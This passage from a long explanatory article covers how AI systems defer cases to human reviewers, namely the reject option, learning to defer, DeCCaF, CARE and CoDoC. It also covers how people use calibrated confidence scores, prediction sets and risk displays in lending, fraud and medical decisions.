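In the pilot the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city also found no convincing evidence that the model was better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and it ended the project late in 2023.

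Some of the reversal may have been chance, since 1,600 applications contain few wrongly flagged people in any one group. The model's training data also came from investigations of people already receiving welfare, while the pilot applied it to new applicants, who may differ from them. Either explanation is a reason to test a model on the people it will flag, and to do so before a flag can delay anyone's benefits.

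## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Amsterdam built its welfare model to pick out applications for caseworkers to investigate. Any system that divides decisions between software and people needs a way to choose which cases people review. The simplest way is to send them the cases the model is least sure about. This works if people are about equally good at every case. Otherwise, the system also needs to estimate how likely each person is to be right on a given case.

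### The reject option

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed letters, should decline to classify a case, which researchers call the reject option. The machine should decline when the expected loss from an error is greater than the cost of rejecting the case, which here means paying a person to review it.

Suppose a calibrated model gives a payment a probability p of being fraudulent, and both kinds of error cost 100. The system chooses the more likely class, so its chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If a review costs 5, it is worthwhile when that chance is above 5%. Chow's rule therefore sends the payment to a person when p is between 5% and 95%.

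The same reasoning works when the errors have different costs. If a missed fraud costs C_FN, a blocked honest payment costs C_FP, a review costs c and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest option when

c / C_FN < p < 1 − c / C_FP

If a missed fraud costs a firm 200, a blocked honest payment costs 50 and a review costs 5, the firm should review payments with a fraud probability between 2.5% and 90%. If a review cost more than 40, the firm should review nothing, because its expected loss on a payment is never more than 40 when it automatically chooses the better of approving and blocking.

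The range shrinks a lot if the reviewer makes mistakes. A reviewer who misses 20% of frauds and blocks 5% of honest payments is worth using only when the probability of fraud is between about 4.6% and 49%. Above 49%, blocking the payment automatically is cheaper than paying a reviewer who might let a fraud through.

### Diminishing returns from review

Muric and Minton model how accuracy improves as people review more cases, assuming calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. If all errors count equally, reviewing the cases with scores closest to 50% prevents the most errors. Reviewing a hundred cases scored at 50% prevents about 50 errors, compared with about five for a hundred cases scored at 95%. A team that starts with the most uncertain cases therefore gains less from each further review.

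In the main simulation, most of the 10,000 scores lay near 0 or 1. When people reviewed 20% of cases, the best pair of thresholds gave an F1 score of about 0.93. As the share of cases reviewed grew, precision rose quickly and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually.

They also applied the method to their own record-matching system and calculated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of cases. But they didn't have the correct answers for those records, so they estimated the errors from the model's own probabilities. If the model was overconfident, the true F1 was lower, and this calculation couldn't have revealed that.

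The thresholds also depend on the performance measure. For a calibrated model, the single threshold that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1. If the best possible F1 is 0.6, the threshold is 30%, so the most useful cases to review are not centred on 50%. A bank that wants to limit its financial losses should base its thresholds on the costs of its errors instead, and its daily review capacity may further narrow the range of cases it reviews.

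### When the least confident case is the wrong one to send

Suppose a team can review only one of two cases, and all errors cost the same.

| | Chance the model is right | Chance the person is right | Effect of sending the case to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case X | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Case Y | 85% | 98% | +13 points |

A system that selects cases only by the model's confidence will send case X to a person, which will lower the chance of a correct decision on that case by 10 percentage points. Sending case Y instead would have raised the chance of a correct decision on Y by 13 points. X might be a blurred scan that nobody can read well, while Y might be a payment that an analyst can verify by phoning the customer.

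The value of sending a case to a person is the person's chance of being right minus the model's. If the person is always right, this equals the model's chance of error, as in Chow's rule. If the person is equally likely to be right on every case, the best cases to send are still those where the model is least confident, provided the person does better than the model on them. The model's confidence is a poor basis for choosing cases when the person's accuracy varies from case to case, especially if the person and the model tend to get the same cases wrong.

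A model can also give a high confidence score to a case unlike anything in its training data. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes systems that compare each new image with the training images and send unusual ones to a person. A hospital might use such a check after buying a new scanner. However, an image unlike the training images may be difficult for the radiologist too.

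### Learning to defer

David Madras and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 with a method called learning to defer, which accounts for the person's likely errors as well as the model's. Such a system has a classifier, which predicts the class, and a rejector, which determines whether to keep the case or pass it to a particular person (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*).

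If all errors cost the same, reviews are free and people have unlimited time, the best rule is simple. The classifier decides if

P(classifier is right | x) > P(person j is right | x) for every person j

where x stands for the features of the case. Otherwise the case goes to the person with the highest chance of being right. If the classifier has an 85% chance on a payment, one analyst 80% and another 92%, the payment goes to the second analyst.

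Engineers can use past cases with known outcomes to train a model that estimates, from a case's features, how likely a person is to decide it correctly. This estimate can reflect information that the classifier lacks. If an analyst usually gets large transfers right because she phones the customer, the model can learn that she is accurate on large transfers, even though the calls aren't in the data.

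Madras and colleagues trained two neural networks together, one to classify cases and one to decide whether to defer to a person. When the system keeps a case, the training penalty depends on the classifier's error. When it defers, the penalty is the person's error plus a fixed amount for the review. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed that minimising this penalty doesn't necessarily lead to the best rule, even with unlimited data. They proposed a penalty that does lead to it, using one classifier with "defer" as an extra class.

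Training the classifier together with the rule that defers cases to people lets the classifier specialize in the cases it will keep. Leitão and colleagues point out two drawbacks: the classifier's score will be of little use to an analyst who receives a deferred case, and if several analysts are off sick, the classifier will have to decide cases it never learned to handle. Training the classifier separately on all cases avoids both problems.

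Early versions also needed the person's decision on every training case, and later versions for teams needed every member's decision on each one. If all ten analysts in a team had to review the same cases, the team would get through only a tenth as many. Introducing the method in a working fraud department therefore takes a lot of analysts' time.

### Deferral in medicine

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses the AI's scores, clinicians' opinions and confirmed diagnoses from past cases to learn which score ranges to leave to the AI and which to pass to clinicians. It doesn't need the images. It could learn, for instance, that a clinician's review helps more at a score of 0.85 than at 0.7, but it can't distinguish between two patients with the same score.

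On past data from UK breast screening, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. In tests on tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. These results are promising but retrospective. The clinicians had read the images as part of their ordinary work and might have read them differently if software had sent them only selected cases.

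*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* describes a similar system for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising advanced disease, and the model was better at the early stages. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92% in the test sets.

Choosing cases by the model's confidence alone can also work well. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a model diagnosed pneumonia by itself in just over half the cases, and a group of people decided the rest together. The combination was more accurate than either radiologists or AI alone. Some of the gain may have come from using a group, which costs more than a single radiologist.

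Other studies show that a model's confidence can be used to find its mistakes, but they don't show that people would correct them. In *Classification with a Deferral Option and Low-Trust Filtering for Automated Seizure Detection*, the classifier's performance improved steadily as it deferred the recordings it was least confident about, and became perfect when it deferred half. Deferring random recordings brought no improvement on average. The scores evidently covered only the recordings the classifier kept.

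*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* reports a score for all patients, but assumes that every deferred patient gets the correct diagnosis, so a system that deferred everyone would get a perfect score. A hospital needs to know how often its own doctors are right on the cases the system would send them.

Another way to select cases for further review is to choose those on which the AI and a human reader disagree. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, AI and a person both read photographs of the back of the eye, and a further human decision settled disagreements. This took less human reading than using two people and performed comparably in some settings. MASAI instead used the AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

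### DeCCaF: dividing alerts among a team

A fraud department has to decide which analyst reviews each alert, and even its best analyst can't review them all. Alves and colleagues designed a system called DeCCaF for this problem.

DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, which is what a fraud department normally has. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict fraud and a second model to predict whether a given analyst will be right. The second model is trained on the whole team's decisions, with the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn both what analysts have in common and how they differ. This helps when each analyst has made few decisions.

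Both models give more weight to expensive mistakes during training. In the main test, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as wrongly refusing an honest applicant, so each fraudulent application got 17.5 times the weight of an honest one.

Each analyst can review a limited number of alerts per day or shift, and DeCCaF assigns the whole batch at once. Suppose analysts A and B can each take one more alert. A has a 95% chance of being right on the first alert and 90% on the second, while B has 90% and 60%. Giving the first alert to A, the better analyst for it, leaves the second to B, for an expected total of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the two raises the total to 1.80. DeCCaF uses a general-purpose solver to search for the best combination across hundreds or thousands of alerts.

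Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, with nine analysts and a classifier sharing the alerts. They created six scenarios by varying the number of alerts and the relative costs of errors. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. Judging from the published costs, this saving appears to be relative to an earlier learning-to-defer method, which DeCCaF beat in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, the comparison was inconclusive, and DeCCaF did no better than assigning alerts at random.

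All nine analysts were simulated. A formula set each one's chance of error based on the details of the application and the score of the model that raised the alert. Real analysts get tired, learn from each other and change their methods, so their errors are probably harder to predict. The test also required the system to give roughly a tenth of the alerts to each analyst and to the classifier, so it doesn't show how many alerts a bank should automate.

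Predicting rare mistakes was difficult even with simulated analysts. In the sixth scenario, only 0.3% of decisions were missed frauds. Each analyst had about 2,900 past decisions, so the model had only about nine such mistakes per analyst to learn from. It was worse than chance at ranking cases by how likely an analyst was to be right.

Alves and colleagues found another reason for caution when they used the earlier FiFAR dataset to compare three ways of sharing cases among 50 simulated analysts. The simplest method automatically rejected the applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random and accepted the rest. The other two tried to predict which analyst would do best. On the main tests, the simplest method had a total cost of 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the other two and 918 for the model alone.

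Assigning the whole batch at once did beat the simple method when all the analysts on the team had more predictable habits, such as relying on a few features or being easily swayed by the score. A fraud department should therefore test any such system against random assignment, with real analysts, before adopting it. Simulated people remain common in this research. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026), for example, uses them in a new benchmark that includes healthcare decisions.

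### CARE: learning from each answer

When a person corrects a model's decision, the system could use the correction to handle similar cases better. But changing the model can make its old threshold unsafe. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called CARE that updates both the model and the threshold.

CARE starts by sending many cases to people. From their answers, it learns how far the AI's probability tends to be from the human answer, and it corrects the probabilities for similar cases accordingly. For example, if people keep rejecting the AI's warnings about one type of harmless video, CARE will lower its risk estimate for other videos of that type.

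CARE then sets a new threshold by holding back some of the answered cases in turn and checking how confident the corrected model was when it got them wrong. Uncertain cases were more likely to reach a person, so CARE weights the answered cases differently to compensate. It accepts the model's decision only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. Under CARE's assumptions, the chance that the final decision is wrong stays below a user-chosen limit at every step, even while the model is changing.

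Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four tasks, none of them in medicine, lending or fraud detection. The table compares it with a system that sets a threshold on the AI's confidence but doesn't learn from people's answers. Both had an error limit of 5%, and the figures for the simpler system include the human answers needed to set it up.

| Task | Cases sent to people, threshold only | Cases sent to people, CARE | Final error rate, CARE |
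|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting collisions in driving | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| Detecting hate speech (one of eight AI models) | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| Detecting workplace hazards on video | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| Deciding whether a robot should act on an instruction | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.8% |

Across the experiments, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the systems it was compared with. In the driving test, it sent people 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases and 25.6% of the last 1,000.

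The guarantee assumes that people are always right. The "human" answers in the experiments were the benchmarks' reference answers or, in the driving test, the output of a more detailed simulation. If people had answered the 26.6% of driving cases set aside for them and got 10% of those wrong, the overall error rate would have risen by about 2.7 percentage points to 7%, well above the 5% limit. To stay within the limit, they could have got only about 2.4% of their cases wrong. The clinicians in the seven diagnostic studies described earlier gave a wrong first answer in 17% to 41% of cases.

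This calculation is probably too favorable to CARE, because wrong answers would also train it to make wrong corrections, and a lender might not discover them for years.

CARE also assumes that new cases come from the same population as old ones. This held in the driving test because the scenarios were in random order, but fraud changes over time. If the model is confident that a new scam's payments are legitimate, CARE won't send them to a person for review, so it can't learn to recognise the scam. Pearson (2024) identifies changing conditions as a weakness of learning to defer more generally.

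A bank can reduce this risk by also sending analysts a random sample of payments, but very few of these will be fraudulent. Customers' complaints may reveal the scam sooner, though only after some customers have lost money.

### What deferral does to the reviewer

Once a system handles the easy cases, reviewers see mostly hard ones, and each review may take longer. A team that could review 200 mixed cases a day might manage only 100 hard ones, so a limit based on the number of cases can overload it.

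Deferral can also make the better of two analysts look worse. Suppose analyst A is right on 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while B is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. A sensible system gives A the hard cases and B the easy ones. A will then be right 80% of the time and B 90%, although A is better at both kinds of case. A manager who awards bonuses based on these figures will favor B.

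Alves and colleagues recommend occasionally giving every analyst some randomly selected cases. Managers can then compare analysts fairly, and engineers can check whether the system's estimates of the analysts' accuracy are still right. Deferral itself may make those estimates out of date, because an analyst who has spent months on difficult cases may not judge them as before.

### Groups whose cases go to a person more often

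Deferral can affect groups of people very differently even if nobody intended it to. If the lender described earlier used its thresholds of 8% and 16%, the applicants with full credit files, who scored 4% or 20%, would all get an immediate answer. Those with thin files all scored 12%, so they would all have to wait for an underwriter.

Human review may help people with thin credit files if the underwriter can look at payslips or ask about a gap in their records. It may harm them if they lose the house they want to buy because of the wait, or if the underwriter is prejudiced. The lender can't know whether review helps or harms applicants without checking what happens to those reviewed.

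People whose cases the model keeps can also be worse off. Erik Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that letting a model decline uncertain cases can raise its average accuracy on the rest while widening the accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a model makes 10 errors on 100 people from one group, and eight of those errors are among the 20 cases it defers. Its error rate on the other 80 falls from 10% to 2.5%. On 100 people from a second group, it makes 20 errors, but only two are among the 20 cases it defers. Its error rate on the other 80 rises from 20% to 22.5%, because it made most of its errors on this group with high confidence.

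The choice of reviewer also affects how errors are distributed between groups. In the main FiFAR tests, the simple method wrongly refused applicants aged 50 and over about 3.4 times as often as younger ones. Assigning whole batches of cases according to predicted errors reduced this to between 2.7 and 3.1 times, but cost more overall. Madras and colleagues' original method could include a penalty for such gaps in error rates.

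A system can treat groups very differently even when its error rates for them are similar. In the driving test, Zhang and colleagues divided the cases into six types. CARE's final error rate was between 3.0% and 4.5% for every type, but it sent 10% of one type to a person and 57% of another. If these had been groups of loan applicants, an underwriter would have reviewed applications from one group more than five times as often as from the other. A lender should therefore compare waiting times and requests for documents between groups, as well as the accuracy of the automatic and human decisions.

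## How people use a confidence score they are shown

When a system passes a case to a person, it usually includes the score. A loan officer who reads "80% likely to repay" has to decide how much it should change their own view of the applicant. Experiments suggest that people can use even an accurate score poorly, partly because they misread probabilities and partly because they can't tell how much of the score repeats what they already know. Engineers often assume that accuracy is enough for people to use a score well.

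### Does calibration change what people do?

Nizri and colleagues calibrated two neural networks, one that forecast rain and one that predicted loan repayment. Calibration cut the average error in the networks' probabilities from several percentage points to less than one. They then tested whether people responded differently to the corrected scores.

The participants were US online workers, 150 in the rain test and 175 in the loan test, and each went through 20 cases. In the rain test, they imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw the probability of rain, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan test, they read about the borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. After each case, they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the system.

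Each person saw one of five versions of the score. Two were the original and the calibrated score. Two more applied an adjustment based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. The fifth was a control, with numbers like the adjusted ones but outcomes chosen at random. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

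w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 5% like about 11%. To compensate, the adjustment displays a calibrated 80% as about 94%, which is meant to lead the reader to treat it as 80%.

Calibration alone made no clear difference to people's trust or to how closely their ratings followed the score. Ratings followed the score most closely when it was both adjusted and calibrated, though in the loan test the advantage over the adjusted but uncalibrated score could have been due to chance. People trusted the random score least and the other versions about equally.

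People understandably didn't notice the calibration. If forecasts of 80% come true only 71% of the time, someone who sees 20 of them will count about 14 successes instead of 16.

The effect of the adjustment is harder to interpret, because people can follow a score more closely without making better decisions. Nizri and colleagues didn't report whether any group made better decisions. In the loan test, participants who approved a loan gained as much if the borrower repaid as they lost if the borrower defaulted, and a rating of 5 doubled the stakes of a 4. Going by the score alone, the best strategy was to answer 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not. Someone using it would answer 5 for loans scored at 60%, 75% and 90%, so their ratings wouldn't follow the score at all. A more cautious participant who answered 3, 4 and 5 would follow the score perfectly but expect to earn less. The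 adjustment also spreads the scores further apart, which could strengthen the link between scores and ratings even if nobody understood the probabilities any better.

The adjusted numbers are also known to be wrong. A lender that used the displayed 94% chance of repayment to calculate its expected losses would assume a 6% risk of default when the real risk was 20%. The formula is inconsistent too, since if the screen showed the chance of default instead of repayment, it would display that same 20% risk as about 13% rather than 6%.

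Some evidence suggests that exaggerated scores can help. Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than its accuracy justified. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight. Exaggeration would presumably backfire where people already follow the AI too readily.

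### Human alignment

Even someone who understands probabilities perfectly may not be able to make the best use of a calibrated score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this for decisions in which the person also forms their own view. Suppose a doctor rates her suspicion of a disease as low or high before seeing an AI's score, which is either 0.4 or 0.6. The four combinations of suspicion and score are equally common, and she should treat anyone whose risk is above 45%.

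| Doctor's suspicion | AI's score | Patients who have the disease | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 50% | Treat |
| Low | 0.6 | 30% | Don't treat |
| High | 0.4 | 30% | Don't treat |
| High | 0.6 | 90% | Treat |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the disease rate is 40% among all patients scored 0.4 and 60% among those scored 0.6. The doctor's suspicion is useful too, since 40% of the patients she is less worried about have the disease, compared with 60% of the others. Yet among the patients she is less worried about, she should treat those scored 0.4 and not those scored 0.6.

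If a missed case counts as a loss of 55 and an unnecessary treatment as a loss of 45, the best policy reduces the total loss by 50 for every four patients, compared with treating nobody. The four patients represent each combination of high or low score and strong or weak suspicion. The best policy sometimes counts a higher score or a stronger suspicion against treatment, which no sensible doctor would do without being told to. A doctor who never does this can reduce the loss by at most 45, by treating only when both are high. Treating every patient with a score of 0.6 would reduce it by 30.

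Part of this pattern could arise if the AI mistook old scars for disease and the doctor knew about the scars from the patient's history. Her suspicion would then be low for many of the AI's false alarms, so a high score would be weaker evidence of disease in patients she already thought unlikely to have it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if the true probability never falls when the person's confidence, the AI's score or both go up. If h and b are the person's confidence and the AI's score in one group of cases, and h′ and b′ are those in another, then

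P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The largest violation in the example is the 20-percentage-point drop from 50% to 30%. If a score is perfectly aligned, there is always a best policy under which higher confidence never makes the decision-maker less likely to act. Following such a policy when the score is slightly misaligned causes a loss at most proportional to the misalignment.

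One remedy is to recalibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. When the doctor's suspicion was low, the screen would show 50% instead of 0.4 and 30% instead of 0.6. But she would have to record her suspicion before seeing the score, and the hospital would need enough past cases at every level of suspicion.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also looked for misalignment in existing data on 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes with an AI's help. The scores were close to aligned only in the cities task, which was also the only one where people with the AI did better than the AI alone. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in other ways.

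### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment in which they controlled the alignment. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. After seeing the AI's probability that the card was red, they could change their guess. Each person played 24 rounds and earned a bonus for correct guesses.

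Of the 703 people recruited, 302 only supplied data for realigning the AI's score. The other 401 were split into four groups. In three of these, the AI gave the same calibrated probabilities, and the researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards tended to match the AI's score even when the whole pile didn't. The fourth group saw cards chosen the same way, but with a score recalibrated for each level of participants' confidence.

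When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. However, changing the cards also gave the AI less chance to correct a bad guess in the least aligned group, where the cards and the AI often pointed to the same wrong colour.

The fourth group gives a cleaner test of recalibration because it saw the same kind of cards as the least aligned group. Recalibration cut the largest violation from 20 percentage points to 12, but people chose the best colour only about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was weak in rounds where the first guess had been wrong. The theory is sound, but a hospital would need a bigger benefit to justify asking doctors for their confidence before showing them each score.

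Alignment might still help people learn from experience. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied how quickly someone could learn when to act. Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and the AI can give any whole percentage from 0 to 100. Without alignment, the person may have to learn the right decision for each of 404 combinations, but with alignment they need to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence.

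Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure the total loss from mistakes made while learning. In the worst case, this loss grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of possible human and AI confidence values and T is the number of decisions. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps the loss to roughly √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on the number of possible AI confidence values.

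They tested this with learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that searched for thresholds learned faster on all five except the income task, where alignment was worst. The test had no new human participants, so it is not yet known whether people learn the same way. Unlike a lender, the algorithms also received the correct answer after every decision.

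### Learning what a score is worth

People can learn to correct for a biased score if they get prompt feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a short animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour was most common, and the AI's confidence. They had to say whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help them judge. The AI was right half the time, and people found out after each of the 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

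| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with a consistently overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. But about 44% of those shown a reversed score, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, never learned to use it well, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

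This result is encouraging for calibration errors that always go in the same direction. But the participants only had to learn what one number meant, and they got an answer within seconds, which a loan officer doesn't.

A confidence score is most useful if it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this separation with the AUC, applied to right and wrong answers instead of positive and negative cases. They tested its effect with 110 people and five AI assistants. In the task, one colour was more common than the others. Participants chose a colour, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then answered again.

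| AI's accuracy | Separation of right and wrong answers | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 (none) | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the same AI accuracy, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% when the confidence score better separated the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. The 55% accurate AI helped people more than the 66% accurate ones with separations of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89, because people knew when to ignore it. A hospital could therefore choose the wrong classifier if it compared only their accuracy.

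A separation of 0.99 is unrealistically high for many systems. Qwen3-32B, the language model described earlier, scored only 0.66 with its stated confidence, and recalibration generally can't raise that figure.

### How the AI's confidence changes a person's own

Someone who works with an AI may gradually adopt its level of confidence. Jingshu Li and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and that the change lasted after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on whether their decisions were correct reduced the effect. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), the shift worsened calibration for most of those people, who were already overconfident.

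This is a problem for any system that relies on the person's own confidence. A score that engineers aligned with a doctor's suspicions may no longer be aligned after she has used it for a year, and her opinion may also be less useful as a second reading.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tests whether the same tendency could be useful in training. 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that indicate cancer when there are too many of them. They judged 100 cells and learned the true answer each time, then judged another 100 and saw the AI's answer each time. In a final test they had neither feedback nor the AI.

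The AI was about 94% accurate, and each person saw its answers in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Another saw calibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the people who saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average squared gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 0.063 to 0.041, but hardly changed in the other groups. The novices had started out far too certain, and the AI's cautious probabilities were a better example to follow, but they didn't learn which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

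The test was in the same session, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. The result also wouldn't justify showing overcautious scores to a doctor who is treating a patient. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and telling people about any change made to it for teaching. Toned-down scores helped people who would later work without the AI, while Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggerated scores helped people who were using it.

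### How radiologists used an AI's probabilities

All of these participants were lay people, and most of their tasks were simple. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's probability for each possible finding. The radiologists then gave their own probabilities and said what they would recommend.

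The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's probabilities did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions tended to improve diagnoses when the predictions were confident and worsen them when the predictions were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, when much of it came from the same image they had just examined.

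Counting the same evidence twice can cause a large error. Suppose 5% of patients have a certain disease, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. If the AI's score reflects only the base rate and the shadow, it will be about 17%. A radiologist who sees the same shadow and raises the score to account for it will multiply the odds by 4 again and arrive at 46%. Calibration can't prevent this error, because the AI's 17% is correct until the radiologist adjusts it.

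This may be why the radiologists had more trouble than the people in the dot experiments. Li and Steyvers' participants were shown a number that was either their only evidence or clearly separate from what they had seen, and they soon learned how reliable it was. A radiologist has to judge how much the classifier's reading of an image overlaps with their own, and may not learn the right answer for months, if ever.

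Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) found that years of practice, specialist training and familiarity with AI didn't reliably predict which of 140 radiologists would benefit from AI help.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone than to a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, later made the broader argument, described earlier, for separate roles. The experiment is strong evidence about how professionals combine probabilities with their own reading, but the MASAI trial shows that a different display and workflow can produce much better results.

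### A number, a band, a frequency or a set

A system can show the same risk in several ways. Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 20% risk of infection.

| Display | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Number | 20% |
| Risk band | Medium (10% to 30%) |
| Frequency | 20 of 100 patients like this one have an infection |
| Conformal prediction set | Infection, no infection |

A numeric score gives the most detail, and a doctor can compare it directly with a treatment threshold, but people don't necessarily make better decisions when they see it. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that a confidence score helped people judge when to trust a model but wasn't enough to improve the decisions they made with it. One reason was that people often didn't know enough to correct the model when it was wrong.

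A risk band is quicker to read than a percentage but hides differences within the band. If the treatment threshold is 12%, a patient rated "medium" could be above or below it. Bands work best when their limits match the points where the action changes, as in the traffic-light systems that banks use for loans.

A verbal confidence label is riskier without a number, because people interpret the same words differently. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the terms used in UN climate reports on people in 24 countries. Readers took phrases such as "very likely", which officially means at least 90%, to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official ones. Adding the numerical range to the phrase brought interpretations closer to the official meaning.

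A label can also contain a recommendation. Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people how to respond to a mental health emergency, with advice from an AI that was biased against Black and Muslim men. Both groups' decisions became biased when the AI recommended calling the police, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. People may be less likely to copy the AI's mistake when they have to judge what a flag means for the case.

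Stating a risk as a frequency can make it easier to understand but also more vivid. Paul Slovic and colleagues (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. Of those who read that he had a 20% chance of violence, 21% refused to discharge him. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41% refused. The risk was the same, so a hospital could change how many people it detained by changing the format.

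Shiye Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested showing uncertainty as a frequency in a simulated skin cancer screening task. Showing calibrated uncertainty alone wasn't enough, but showing it as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI and made them less likely to stick to their first opinion. This is probably the most direct evidence in favour of frequencies, though a screening exercise is much less demanding than work in a clinic.

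A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers, built so that the right one is on it in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. To build one, engineers take past cases with known answers and check the probability the model gave each correct answer. Suppose this was at least 15% in nine cases out of ten. For a new patient, the system then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If pneumonia has 60%, heart failure 25%, tuberculosis 10% and everything else 5%, the list will contain pneumonia and heart failure. The exact method also makes a small correction for the number of past cases. A long list means that the model's prediction is uncertain.

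The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and only on average over all cases. Because fraud is rare, a system that answered "honest" for every payment would easily meet the 90% target. Engineers can require 90% separately for frauds and for honest payments, but more of the lists may then contain both answers. For a yes-or-no question, a list of both answers gives less information than a probability.

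Experiments on prediction sets have mostly used questions with many possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people classified images and text more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that were equally likely to include the right answer. Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit depended on the task. On easy images, sets were no better than showing the AI's top answer, and sometimes worse. Sets had some advantage on images unlike the AI's training data, especially when the sets were short.

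Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) went further and stopped people from choosing an answer outside the set. In an experiment with 2,751 participants, this led to more accurate answers than letting them choose freely. Apparently, people who could choose freely went outside the set too often when it contained the right answer. But a hospital could hardly forbid doctors from diagnosing outside the set, particularly since up to one set in ten will not contain the right answer.

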